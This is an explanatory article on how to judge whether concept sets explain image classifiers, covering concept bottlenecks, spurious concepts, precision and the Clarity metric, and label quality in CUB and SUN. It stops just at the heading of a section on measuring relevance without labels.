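# How to Tell Whether a Set of Concepts Explains a Model: Relevance, Sparsity and Spurious Concepts

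## What is a concept-based explanation, and what must a concept set do to explain a model?

A concept-based explanation explains a machine learning model's output using properties that people have words for. If an image classifier labels a photo "vehicle", the explanation might be that the photo contains wheels. The main alternative for image models is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered for a decision. It can mark the region around a wheel, but the viewer still has to guess whether the model responded to the wheel's shape, its rubber or the road underneath. A list of concepts names the property, but somebody chose the vocabulary, and often a second model matched the words to the photo. The list can therefore sound plausible even when it has little to do with the photo or the classifier.

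*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function that gives every input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), called the concept's activation. Many methods use raw scores on other scales instead. A concept is active for an input when its activation exceeds a chosen threshold. The concept set contains all the available concepts, whether or not they are active for a given input. This definition covers nearly every method in the field, but it also allows concepts that don't correspond to anything a person could name.

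The earlier paper *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) set more requirements. It acknowledged that a concept is hard to define precisely, but listed three requirements: each example of a concept should be meaningful on its own, and mean roughly the same thing to different people; the examples should resemble one another and differ from those of other concepts; and the concept should be necessary for predicting the class correctly. None of these requires the concept to be present in the particular photo being explained. That hardly mattered for the paper's own method, which cut its concepts out of photos as image segments, but it matters when concepts are words.

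### Four ways to obtain concepts

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, represent a concept, such as stripes, with a concept activation vector (CAV). They pass photos that show the concept and random photos through a trained network, then fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups by their activations at one layer. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the dividing plane. To test whether "zebra" depends on stripes, they compute for each zebra photo whether a small step along the CAV would raise the zebra score, and report the share of photos for which it would. Any set of images yields a vector, even a random set, so they repeat the fit against fresh random photos, typically 500 times, and keep the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

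A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is built to predict concepts first and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained one to grade arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and another to identify bird species using 112 attributes. This training needs concept labels, which are expensive. Later variants avoid that expense by having a language model propose the concepts and CLIP score them. CLIP is a vision-language model that places images and texts in one vector space, where closeness measures how well a text fits an image. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that these scores are only as reliable as CLIP, which may not reflect what is in an individual image.

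Decomposition expresses an image's embedding, the vector that a model like CLIP computes for it, as a weighted sum of word embeddings, without using a classifier. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) use a vocabulary of 15,000 words and two-word phrases that are common in image captions. For each image, they look for the smallest set of words whose weighted sum points in nearly the same direction as the embedding, and they recommend using 10 to 30 words. The weights can't be negative, because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) replace the separate search for each image with a single learned mapping, trained to preserve how similar the images are to one another.

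Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find the concepts first and name them afterwards. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each internal activation of a model from a few of them. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained one on CLIP and named each direction with the closest of 20,000 common English words. The method is appealing because the features come from the model itself, but each name is only the best match in the word list. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, stress that small changes in training or dictionary size can produce very different features that rebuild the activations about equally well. In their account, CBMs and SAEs have the same geometry, a set of directions combined in non-negative amounts, but the directions are selected by human labels in a CBM and by reconstruction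 in an SAE.

### From concept scores to a class

Concept scores from any of these sources can feed a final linear layer, and then one piece of arithmetic serves them all:

*a* = *f*(*x*),  *y* = *Wa*

Here *x* is the input, *a* holds one activation per concept, *W* holds one weight for each pair of class and concept, and *y* holds the class scores. The class with the highest score wins. A concept's contribution to a class is its activation multiplied by its weight for that class, and the contributions, plus a constant if the layer has one, add up to the class score. (Kim and colleagues' original test has no such layer and yields sensitivities, which do not add up to anything.)

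*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an explanation of this form for a photo that a scene classifier labels "bedroom". It has 37 weighted concepts, starting with "bed" (+4.2), "coffee-table" (−1.5), "sky" (+1.3) and "sofa" (−1.3), and ending with "flower" (−0.1). The weight for "bed" makes sense, and so does the one for "coffee-table", since a coffee table suggests a living room. It is less obvious why "sky" should count as evidence for a bedroom.

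In a smaller, invented example, a classifier labels a photo "kitchen" and lists four active concepts. The photo shows a stove and a tiled wall. Nobody is in it, so there is no chef, and a photo can't show "spicy". The numbers below are made up to match this example.

| Active concept | In the photo? | Activation | Weight for "kitchen" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stove | yes | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
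| tiled wall | yes | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| chef | no | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| spicy | no | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The kitchen score is 2.7, and a third of it comes from the absence of a person. Zero weights like those of "tiled wall" and "spicy" are common, since training often penalises weights so that few are nonzero. A concept with zero weight can be active, and appear on a list of active concepts, without affecting the class score.

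### Presence, reliance and use

People can easily confuse three questions about such a list: whether the concept is in the input, whether the model relies on it, and whether a person can use the list.

Presence is easy to judge for "stove", but borderline cases need a rule. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark for false statements in image descriptions, counts as a hallucination anything the image does not support, including detail more specific than the image allows. Its guidelines accept "This is a street in Paris" when the Eiffel Tower stands in the background and reject "This is a beach in Thailand" for a generic tropical beach. By that rule, "chef" fails because the photo has no trace of one, even though kitchens make chefs likely. A chef's jacket on a hook would make it arguable. "Spicy" fails too, although a dataset can make this less clear, because annotators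 sometimes label photos with properties that aren't visible.

Whether a model relies on a concept is a fact about the model. In a bottleneck model, we can test this by changing the concept's score and recomputing the output. Setting "chef" to zero lowers the kitchen score from 2.7 to 1.8, so a rival class that scores 2.0 with no contribution from "chef" would now win. Koh and colleagues note that such an intervention changes the model's predicted value of the concept, not the concept in the world. In their example, swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it, but correcting the model's swelling score can still improve its diagnosis. Similarly, a classifier can depend on its "chef" score even though a room doesn't need a chef in it to be a kitchen.

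It is harder to establish that a finished model with no bottleneck relies on a concept. A classifier fitted to a network's internal activations may detect a concept that the network never uses. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) reports this problem from the literature on probing. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared how well a simple model could learn a class with how well it could learn the concepts used to explain that class. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and all five were harder to learn than "bathroom". If a model recognises the room more easily than the bathtub, there is reason to doubt that it uses the bathtub to identify the room.

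In a bottleneck model, a contribution from "chef" shows that the model relies on the number labelled "chef", but that number may carry other information about the class. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) obtained high accuracy from bottlenecks whose "concepts" were random strings. If a method first rebuilds the model's activations out of concepts, its contributions describe the rebuilt model, so their value depends on how closely the rebuilt model matches the original.

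Presence and reliance vary independently, and the kitchen photo has a concept for every combination.

| | The classifier relies on it | The classifier does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Present in the photo** | stove | tiled wall |
| **Absent from the photo** | chef | spicy |

A test that checked only whether a concept is present in the image would approve "tiled wall", which explains nothing about this decision, while one that checked only whether the model relies on the concept would approve "chef", which is wrong for the image. Cases like "chef" are common in practice. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, found classifiers that kept their accuracy by exploiting concepts that help to tell the classes apart but are wrong for the image. They call a model's capacity to do this its flexibility. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the listed concepts are correct for the image.

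People must also be able to use the explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 participants to pick out which concepts of an explanation they could see in an image. With 8 concepts to check, participants recognised on average 71.7% of those in the image; with 32, they recognised 56.8%. The explanations also gave little help in predicting the model's output. Participants who saw 8 concepts predicted it correctly 64.8% of the time, against 60.0% for those who saw only example images, and individual results varied so widely that the difference means little. So a list can be too long to use even if its concepts are true and the model relies on them. A short list can be easy to read even if it includes "chef". Which concepts are useful also depends on the task. Someone looking for faults in the classifier needs "chef" on the list, because it is the fault they are trying to find.

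An explanation can only mention concepts that are in the concept set. If the set lacks "stove", the explanation will attribute predictions to other concepts, however heavily the classifier depends on stoves. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two different collections of labelled images. For the class "hockey arena", the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one collection, and plaything and road with the other. A concept set must cover what is in the inputs and what the model uses, and it must produce explanations with few enough concepts for a reader to check. A larger set helps with coverage but also contains more concepts that can activate by mistake.

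### Two kinds of spurious concept

Researchers use "spurious" for two different defects, and the kitchen photo has both.

A scene-irrelevant concept is active even though nothing in the input shows it. "Chef" and "spicy" are examples. Their activations are wrong for this photo regardless of how the classifier uses them, so the error is in the scoring.

A spurious correlate is a concept that is present in the input and predicts the class, but is not part of what makes the input a member of that class. In the example, "tiled wall" is a spurious correlate. Its activation is correct, but giving it weight can cause errors. A classifier trained on photos in which nearly every kitchen had tiles might rely on them and label a tiled bathroom "kitchen". The classifier in the example gives tiles no weight, so the correlate does no harm.

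The distinction between core and spurious attributes comes from *Salient ImageNet* (2021). Core attributes are always part of an object's definition, while spurious ones tend to occur alongside the object. A follow-up, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), had crowd workers judge five features of a trained network for each class in ImageNet, a large image collection. They judged 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs spurious, including all five features for 15 classes. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) found that the more recent models it examined rely largely on relevant concepts, but that many decisions also use spurious ones, such as water in images of ships. In that study, a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged whether the concepts were relevant or spurious.

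The line between core and spurious concepts is not always sharp, so someone or something has to judge. Defining a core concept as "always part of the object definition" works for objects. Water is spurious for a ship, for example, because a ship without water is still a ship. But this definition is too strict for scenes. A kitchen with a microwave and no stove is still a kitchen, so "stove" would count as spurious, which is plainly not the intent. For scenes, "core" has to mean something like "belongs to what the room is for", and people will disagree about borderline cases.

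One of these two defects can produce the other. If a "chef" detector is trained on photos of chefs in kitchens, it may learn to detect the kitchen as well as the person, or instead of the person. It will then activate for an empty kitchen, so a correlate of the concept has produced a scene-irrelevant activation. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how much this affects CAVs. They trained an ordinary detector for a concept, such as "horse", and ran it on photos without horses until it had wrongly accepted 50 of them. Then they trained a second detector to separate those 50 photos from other horse-free photos, so its training data contained no horses. Averaged over 148 concepts, the second kind of detector correctly classified 74% of test photos with and without the concept, compared with 81% for ordinary detectors and 50% for guessing. The two detectors'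 vectors also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. By comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which are different objects found in similar surroundings, had a similarity of 0.44.

A detector labelled "horse" thus apparently responds in large part to whatever tends to surround horses. The experiment used one older convolutional network and small training sets, so the figures may not carry over to CLIP-type scoring, but the pattern seems to. When Peirone and colleagues averaged the concepts that their 2026 method assigns to ImageNet classes, "tokyo" was the strongest for rickshaws, and "chile" and "indonesia" were among the strongest for volcanoes. Some of the volcanoes in those averages may well be in Chile, but assigning "chile" to a generic photo of a volcano is like assigning "Thailand" to a generic photo of a beach.

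### Three senses of semantic consistency

The term "semantic consistency" covers at least three comparisons, though papers that evaluate concept sets often report it as one quantity. A concept can do well on two of these comparisons and fail the one that matters most for judging whether the concept is present.

It can mean that a concept fits an input, as when a word fits a photo. This is the same as presence. Rao and colleagues use the phrase roughly this way when they describe their features' names as consistent with the images that activate them.

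Consistency can mean that the inputs that activate one concept have something in common. Rao and colleagues showed users the top images for a feature and asked whether the images had something in common, then asked separately how accurate the feature's name was. The user study in *Show and Tell* (2025) asked to what extent a group of images share "a common semantic concept", and *FaCT* (2025) defines consistency as whether a concept activates for similar patterns across images.

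It can also mean that similar inputs receive similar concepts, so that two kitchen photos get similar lists. Peirone and colleagues train for this with a term that pulls together the concept weights of inputs from the same category and pushes apart those of inputs from different categories.

Suppose a feature is named "chef" but activates for every kitchen, staffed or empty. Users will find that its top images have plenty in common, because they are all kitchens. Similar inputs will also have similar concept lists, because every kitchen photo receives the concept. Both scores will be excellent, even though the name is wrong for photos of empty kitchens. A reported figure for semantic consistency means little unless readers know which of the three comparisons produced it.

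### The datasets

Four image collections supply most of the evidence on these questions.

- ImageNet has 1,000 classes, mostly everyday objects and animals, with a class label for each photo and no standard set of concept labels.
- Places365 has 365 classes of scene, "bedroom" among them.
- SUN, in the version that Panousis and Marcos use, has 14,340 photos of scenes in 700 classes, with 102 attributes labelled for each photo. Most are visual, but a few, such as "scary" and "stressful", are not.
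- CUB has 11,788 photos of birds from 200 species, with 312 attributes such as wing colour labelled for each photo.

The labels in CUB are noisy. Koh and colleagues kept 112 of the attributes and set each one by majority vote within a species, so if more than half of the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow is given that label. This removes many errors, but it also marks "black wings" as present in photos where the bird's wings are out of sight. Panousis and Marcos use all 312 attributes with each photo's own labels, so precision figures from the two versions of CUB are not comparable.

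## How is relevance measured when the concepts in each input are labelled?

CUB and SUN include a record of which attributes an annotator saw in each photo. With such a record, we can test for presence by comparing the concepts the model activated with the ones the annotator marked. Several measures can summarise this comparison, and they don't always rank models in the same order.

### Precision, recall and binary accuracy

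Concept precision is the share of active concepts that are present in the input. The invented kitchen photo had four active concepts: "stove", "tiled wall", "chef" and "spicy". Only the first two were present, so its precision is 0.5. Recall is the share of present concepts that are active. To compute it for the kitchen, we would need a full list of what is in the photo. Annotated datasets supply such lists. Binary accuracy is the share of concepts in the set for which the model and the annotator give the same yes-or-no answer.

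Binary accuracy counts every absent concept that the model leaves inactive as correct, and in a large concept set, nearly all the concepts are absent from any one input. CUB has 312 attributes, of which about 30 are true of any one bird. If a model activates 14 attributes for a bird that has 30, and only 3 of the 14 are right, it has wrongly activated 11 attributes and missed 27, but its activations match the annotations for the other 274.

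| Measure | 14 active, 3 of them right | Nothing active |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 3 / 14 = 0.21 | undefined, usually set to 0 |
| Recall | 3 / 30 = 0.10 | 0 |
| Binary accuracy | 274 / 312 = 87.8% | 282 / 312 = 90.4% |

The model that activates nothing scores higher on binary accuracy. Real results are similar. Panousis and Marcos's best model on CUB has a binary accuracy of 90.2%. Their figures imply that an average bird has about 31 true attributes, so a model that activates nothing would score about 90%. On SUN, their best model reaches 89.5%, but only about 7 of the 102 attributes are true of an average scene, so a model that activates nothing would score about 93%.

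Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models*, had already warned that binary accuracy misleads when few labels are positive. Their model agreed with CUB's per-image labels on 81.0% of attributes, but scored only 17.6% on the Jaccard index, which they proposed instead. This index divides the number of correctly activated concepts by the number of concepts that are active, present or both. In the worked example it is 3 / 41, or 0.07. Rao and colleagues used the same index to test their sparse autoencoder's concepts on SUN. Like precision, the Jaccard index ignores concepts that are both inactive and absent, but it also penalizes the model for every concept it misses. For a bird with 30 attributes, a list of ten correct attributes and no false ones would have a precision of 1 but a Jaccard index of only 0.33. That penalty is appropriate when a description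 is supposed to be complete, but harsh when an explanation only has to give the main reasons.

All of these measures depend on the threshold that makes a concept active. Rao and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each concept using held-out photos, so the labels helped to decide what counted as active. Average precision needs no threshold. It ranks all photos by their score for one concept, computes the precision of the list down to each photo that has the concept, and averages those values. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over concepts. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) also needs no threshold. It is the probability that a photo with the concept scores higher than a photo without it. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) chose AUC in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* because accuracy is unsuitable for rare concepts.

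Guessing earns an AUC of 0.5, but its mAP is about equal to the average frequency of the concepts, which is roughly 0.10 on CUB. The mAP of 0.16 that Panousis and Marcos report for CLIP's scores on CUB is therefore close to guessing, as is the AUC of 0.54. A predictor trained on the attribute labels reached an mAP of 0.61 and an AUC of 0.88. CLIP did better on SUN, with an mAP of 0.32 and an AUC of 0.75, but the trained predictor was again far ahead, at 0.74 and 0.95. These figures describe the scores of all the concepts, though, while a reader sees only the concepts that a model finally activates.

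### Clarity: sparsity, precision and class accuracy in one number

Panousis and Marcos propose a measure for that final list, which they call Clarity. It has three components, each between 0 and 1:

- sparsity = 1 − (active concepts / all concepts), averaged over photos;
- precision = (active concepts that are present / active concepts), averaged over photos, with 0 for a photo that has no active concepts;
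- accuracy = the share of photos that the model assigns to the right class using only the active concepts.

Clarity is their harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

One of the CUB models has a sparsity of 0.955, a precision of 0.196 and an accuracy of 0.697. The three reciprocals are 1.05, 5.10 and 1.43, which add up to 7.58, so Clarity is 3 / 7.58 = 0.40. An ordinary average would have been 0.62. The harmonic mean is lower because the smallest component has the largest reciprocal. (A sparsity of 0.955 means about 14 active attributes out of 312, and a precision of 0.196 means that about 3 of them are right. The worked example above is roughly this model.)

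The experiments compare two sources of concept scores: CLIP's similarity between the photo and the attribute's name, which uses no concept labels, and a single layer on top of CLIP's image embedding, trained on the attribute labels. In both cases, a gate for each concept determines whether that concept may contribute to the class score for a given photo, and a concept counts as active if its gate exceeds a threshold. The gates are trained to predict the class while keeping few of them open, without labels for which concepts are present. Panousis and Marcos tried three versions of the gates: an ℓ1 penalty on the total size of the gate values, an ℓ0 penalty that approximately penalizes the number of open gates, and a Bernoulli version that treats each gate as a random switch that is nearly always off by default. For each model, they report results at the threshold with the highest Clarity.

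These are the results with the larger of the two CLIP models they used.

| Concept scores | Gates | CUB accuracy | CUB precision | CUB Clarity | SUN accuracy | SUN precision | SUN Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | ℓ1 | 68.8% | 0.175 | 0.37 | 60.2% | 0.152 | 0.32 |
| CLIP similarity | ℓ0 | 83.2% | 0.153 | 0.33 | 65.1% | 0.104 | 0.23 |
| CLIP similarity | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 0.182 | 0.38 | 62.0% | 0.131 | 0.28 |
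| trained on labels | ℓ1 | 77.3% | 0.474 | 0.67 | 57.3% | 0.232 | 0.41 |
| trained on labels | ℓ0 | 80.0% | 0.339 | 0.56 | 59.7% | 0.270 | 0.45 |
| trained on labels | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 0.538 | 0.72 | 56.4% | 0.345 | 0.51 |

The models that rely on CLIP's similarities classify about as well as the supervised ones, and better on SUN, but their precision is between a third and two thirds that of supervised models with the same gates. The most accurate CUB model in the table activates about 51 attributes per bird, of which about 8 are correct. For a photo of a cactus wren with 34 true attributes, a CLIP-based ℓ0 model selected 27 attributes and got 2 right, while a supervised Bernoulli model selected 12 and got 6 right.

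Attributes drawn at random would have a precision of about 0.10 on CUB and 0.07 on SUN, so the CLIP-based lists are 1.5 to 2.3 times as precise as a random draw. Panousis and Marcos also gave CUB's attributes to three existing designs that limit the number of concepts per class instead of per photo. Label-free CBMs had a precision of 0.169 and classified 70.1% of the birds correctly. Post-hoc CBMs had a precision of 0.109 and Sparse-CBMs 0.100, which is about what a random draw would give. However, Panousis and Marcos point out that these methods were meant for much larger vocabularies than a fixed list of 312 attributes.

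Debole and colleagues also found, on the 112-attribute version of CUB, that a label-free CBM predicted classes almost as well as a CBM trained on human labels but predicted concepts much less well. Its class F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.68 against 0.69, while its concept AUC was 0.25 against 0.91. An AUC of 0.25 would normally be well below guessing, so their scale may not be the usual one, and only the comparison between models is safe to use. They also compared the annotations that vision-language models supply for training with human labels. On CUB, CLIP's annotations had a precision of 0.53, while those from Grounding DINO, a model that locates described objects in a photo, reached 0.97. On Shapes3D, a collection of simple computer-generated scenes, no model's annotations had a precision above 0.32. Precision therefore depends heavily on which model does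 the labelling and on the kind of image.

One comparison in *Clarity* needs correcting. Panousis and Marcos list a plain supervised CBM, which simply activates every attribute whose predicted probability exceeds 0.5, with a Clarity of 0.63, well short of the 0.72 of their best model. But that 0.63 is the harmonic mean of precision and accuracy only. With sparsity included, as in the formula, the plain CBM scores 0.71 and the difference all but disappears. (Two further entries, for models that keep the 32 highest-scoring concepts, match neither version of the formula. The results in the table above do follow from it.)

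The two models have the same Clarity score but differ in accuracy and precision. The plain CBM classifies 61.7% of the birds correctly with a precision of 0.65, and the Bernoulli model 77.5% with 0.54. Raising the plain CBM's threshold increases its precision and lowers its accuracy. At a threshold of 0.0001, it activates 96% of all attributes, with an accuracy of 81.1% and a precision of 0.11. At 0.9, precision rises to 0.88 and accuracy falls to 15.4%. The plain CBM is the better choice for true explanations and the Bernoulli model for correct bird names, but Clarity alone does not show this difference.

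### Objections to Clarity

The sparsity component depends on the size of the vocabulary, which doesn't affect how long a list a person can read. Fourteen active concepts give a sparsity of 0.955 in a vocabulary of 312 and 0.997 in a vocabulary of 5,000. A model with 5,000 concepts could activate 225 of them per photo and still have a sparsity of 0.955. With vocabularies as large as those that language models generate, almost any list counts as sparse, so the component no longer distinguishes between models.

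Panousis and Marcos partly concede this. They say that Clarity can use only precision and accuracy where sparsity is not a goal, and that the ranking of the models in their experiments stayed the same without sparsity. They keep the component because short lists are easier to read. That is a good reason to measure length, but the number of active concepts would measure it better than a percentage of the vocabulary.

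Panousis and Marcos also deliberately left recall out of Clarity, so that a model's description could be informative without being complete. This seems right for explanations, since a person explaining why a bird is a cactus wren doesn't list 34 attributes. But a model could then score well by naming one attribute per photo that is likely to be correct, such as "has two-toned wings", even if its prediction also depended on information it didn't name. Clarity's accuracy component offers some protection, because knowing only that four attributes are present is rarely enough to tell 200 species apart. When Panousis and Marcos let a supervised model keep only its four highest-scoring attributes, precision rose to 0.80, but the model identified just 22.6% of the birds. The protection is weaker if the task has only a few classes, and it fails if the attribute scores carry extra information about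 the class.

Clarity is the harmonic mean of precision, sparsity and accuracy, so a low score on any one of them lowers the result sharply. A model with a precision of 0.196 would have a Clarity of only 0.42 even if its sparsity and accuracy were perfect. Panousis and Marcos regard this as the measure's main advantage. In their view, a concept bottleneck that fails on any of the three has failed as an interpretable model, and strength elsewhere should not make up for it. They describe Clarity as a basic sanity check rather than a full evaluation, and report that it closely matched people's trust in a user study under many different weightings of the components.

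The argument is convincing for precision, because a list of false concepts is a bad explanation even if it is short and the classifier is usually right. It is less convincing for accuracy. A classifier that gets 30% of its photos right can still have excellent explanations, and someone trying to find out why it performs so badly needs them. With a precision of 0.9 and a sparsity of 0.97, its Clarity would be 0.55, lower than that of a more accurate classifier whose concepts are wrong nearly half the time.

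A weakness of precision, and therefore of Clarity, is that it counts every active concept equally, however little it contributes. In a sample screen from the user study, one attribute contributed 0.0013 to the class score and another 1.2227. It would hardly matter if the first were false, but an error in the second would undermine the explanation. A simple fix is to weight each concept by the size of its contribution. In the kitchen example, that would raise precision from 0.5 to 0.67, because "spicy" contributes nothing and "stove" contributes twice as much as "chef". This weighting suits tests of a decision's explanation, but counting all active concepts equally makes more sense when testing the concept detector itself.

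Computing either precision or Clarity requires labels for every photo. Panousis and Marcos accept this as the main limitation of their framework, but they argue that without verified concepts it is hard to tell whether a model is grounded in what the image shows. Their argument depends on the labels being trustworthy.

### How good are the CUB and SUN labels?

In CUB, a single Amazon Mechanical Turk worker labelled each photo, ticking the attributes and rating their certainty from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definitely). *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compares these per-image labels with the class-level labels that Koh and colleagues derived from them by majority vote. The two sets of labels agree in about 82% of cases for the 112 attributes they share. Keeping only the labels that workers were most certain about discards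 almost half of the data and raises agreement only to 84%, so hesitant annotators are not the main cause of the disagreement.

That 82% is also a binary accuracy, so it makes the labels look better than they are, as described above. At 82%, about 20 of the 112 labels differ for an average photo, yet the worker typically marked only about 30 of the full 312 attributes as present.

Saralajew and colleagues identify three reasons for the disagreement. The first is visibility, as with the crows whose black wings are out of sight. The second is variation within a species. If only the males have a red crown and most photos show females, the vote removes "red crown" from the males too. The third is worker error, such as describing the belly and tail of a bird when only its head is in the picture. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker reported an attribute that the class-level label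 marks as absent.

These disagreements change what a good score means. A model that reported exactly what the workers saw would score about 82% against the class-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues trained a standard CBM and a popular variant on those labels, and both scored about 95%. To score that far above 82%, a model has to predict what is typical of the species, whether or not the photo shows it. A model could even score 100% by recognising the species and looking up its list of attributes. The same two designs had a concept accuracy of about 80% when trained and tested on per-image labels. Near-perfect scores on the class-level labels are therefore a reason to doubt that a model is reporting which concepts are in the photo.

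Panousis and Marcos used the per-image labels, which avoid this problem but contain the workers' errors. If a worker overlooked a striped wing, a model that correctly reports it loses precision. But such errors probably don't explain the low precision of the CLIP-based models. The supervised CBM reached a precision of 0.88 against the same labels when it activated only its most confident attributes, so the labels are consistent enough for a model to match them. Part of the gap could still come from labelling conventions. If workers habitually call a dark grey bird "black", a supervised model learns that convention from their labels, whereas CLIP has no way to learn it.

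The audit also raises a doubt about the accuracy component of Clarity. Saralajew and colleagues trained several classifiers to predict the species from only the workers' true labels for the 112 attributes. The best was right 37.5% of the time, whereas CBMs routinely exceed 70%. Saralajew and colleagues don't treat 37.5% as a ceiling, because the labels are noisy and an image model can pick up detail that a yes-or-no label loses. A set of 312 attributes may also allow higher accuracy than 112. But when a model is nearly twice as accurate as the best classifier given the true labels, some of its accuracy probably comes from information that the concepts don't name, and that accuracy still raises its Clarity score.

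Noisy labels affect training as well as testing. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) used the workers' certainty ratings to add realistic noise to CUB, flipping 10% of the labels with a rating of 4, 20% of those with a rating of 3, and so on. A CBM trained in the usual way on the noisy labels had a concept AUC of 0.876 and classified 73.3% of the birds correctly. With a training objective designed to tolerate mislabelling, the same model reached 0.913 and 79.3%. So a low relevance score on CUB may reflect a method's sensitivity to mislabelling as much as its ability to detect the concepts.

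SUN has a different problem, which is that a few of its attributes, such as "stressful", are not visual. If an annotator marked an examination hall as stressful, a model that activates "stressful" for that photo gains precision. For these attributes, precision measures agreement with the annotator's impression rather than the presence of something visible in the photo.

Other datasets are not obviously better. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed the ten datasets that appear most often in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models. CUB, the most popular, appeared in 72 papers and had all four problems they looked for: noisy labels, missing labels, subjective concepts and no clear practical use for correcting a concept. Each of the other nine had at least one of these problems.

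### Benchmarks in which the true concepts are known

One way to avoid bad labels is to generate the images, so that their concepts are known from the start. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) contains 38,400 realistic generated pictures of birds from CUB species, each with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. Image generators tend to produce an ordinary blue jay when given such a request. To prevent this, the authors generated two pictures together, one of a blue jay and one of some other bird with a yellow crown, and forced the two processes to share most of their early steps. A vision-language model then checked whether the new attribute was visible, and the authors kept only the best 10% of the pictures for each combination of species and attribute. People examined samples of the remaining pictures, and the authors dropped any attribute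 that was clearly right in less than 90% of those samples.

A model can get "blue crown" right on a normal blue jay by detecting the crown or by recognising the species, but on an altered bird it has to detect the crown. Bader and colleagues found that neither the CBMs nor the vision-language models they tested could do this reliably. In one example, a CBM shown a blue jay with a yellow crown predicted exactly the attributes of a normal blue jay. The benchmark is demanding in one respect, because it includes only species that a classifier recognised in every generated picture, which makes the species cues unusually strong. However, every picture had also passed a check by a vision-language model, so at least one model could detect the new attribute.

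Skirzyński and colleagues control every attribute in a picture, whereas SUB controls only one. Their first benchmark contains 7,680 different cartoon robots of two fictional types, Glorps and Drents. The robots vary in nine body parts, and a formula determines each robot's type. Pointy feet add 8 points towards "Glorp", and five other features, such as a round head or antennae, add 6 points each. Knees subtract 3 points and elbows subtract 2. The researchers chose the formula's constant so that both types are equally common. Because they know the formula, they can give a model exactly the right concepts, or slightly wrong ones, and see how the model is affected.

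The researchers imitated a mistake that an annotator could realistically make. The robots' feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat, but the training pictures contained only six of them. An annotator working from those pictures might list the six shapes as separate concepts and never think of "pointy". With the right concepts, a CBM classified 84.5% of the test robots correctly, and 92.0% after the researchers corrected every concept to its true value. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88%. With the six foot shapes as concepts, the CBM's accuracy was 77.6% before correction and 85.7% after, still below the ordinary network's.

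After the corrections, both CBMs had perfect precision and recall, meaning that every listed concept was true and no true concept from the set was missing. But 40% of the test robots had feet of an unfamiliar shape. All six foot concepts were correctly marked "absent" for these robots, and the model could not determine whether their feet were pointy. It classified 77% of them correctly, compared with 92% of the others. Relevance metrics compare the concepts in the set with the input, so they can't be used to detect that the set lacks a concept the task needs.

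Two concept detectors with the same average score can differ a great deal in how useful they are, so it is worth reporting the scores of individual concepts, especially those with large weights. For the robots, the researchers corrected the CBM's concepts with answers from either a simulated expert or a language model that looked at the picture. Each was right about 80% of the time, but the expert's corrections recovered 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would bring, and the language model's only 11%. The expert's errors were spread evenly across concepts, while the language model did no better than chance on knees, which were nearly invisible in the small pictures and which the CBM most needed help with. Swapping the two sources' answers for knees alone also swapped the results.

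In the second benchmark, the task is to decide whether a completed Sudoku grid is valid. There are 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and each is true if that row, column or block contains every digit once. The grid is valid only if all 27 are true. If each concept is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, 24% of grids have at least one wrong concept. If each is wrong 3% of the time, 56% do. The researchers saw a similar effect when they made the handwritten digits harder to read. Each detector became only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of grids with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. The share of grids that a standard CBM could handle without human help, while staying 99% accurate on them, fell from 79.8% to 58.8%. A concept accuracy of 97% may therefore be too low to be useful when a decision requires every concept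 to be right.

Skirzyński and colleagues intend the benchmarks for finding out why a model fails, not for ranking models, and they warn that the absolute figures may be too optimistic for real data. The benchmarks are clean because each concept is definitely present or absent, but this simplification is also their main limitation as tests of relevance. A robot either has knees or it doesn't, and the program that draws it determines which. Many concepts in real vocabularies are less clear, such as whether a wing is "grey" or "black", or whether a room is "stressful", and no program can settle them.

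## How can relevance be measured without concept labels?

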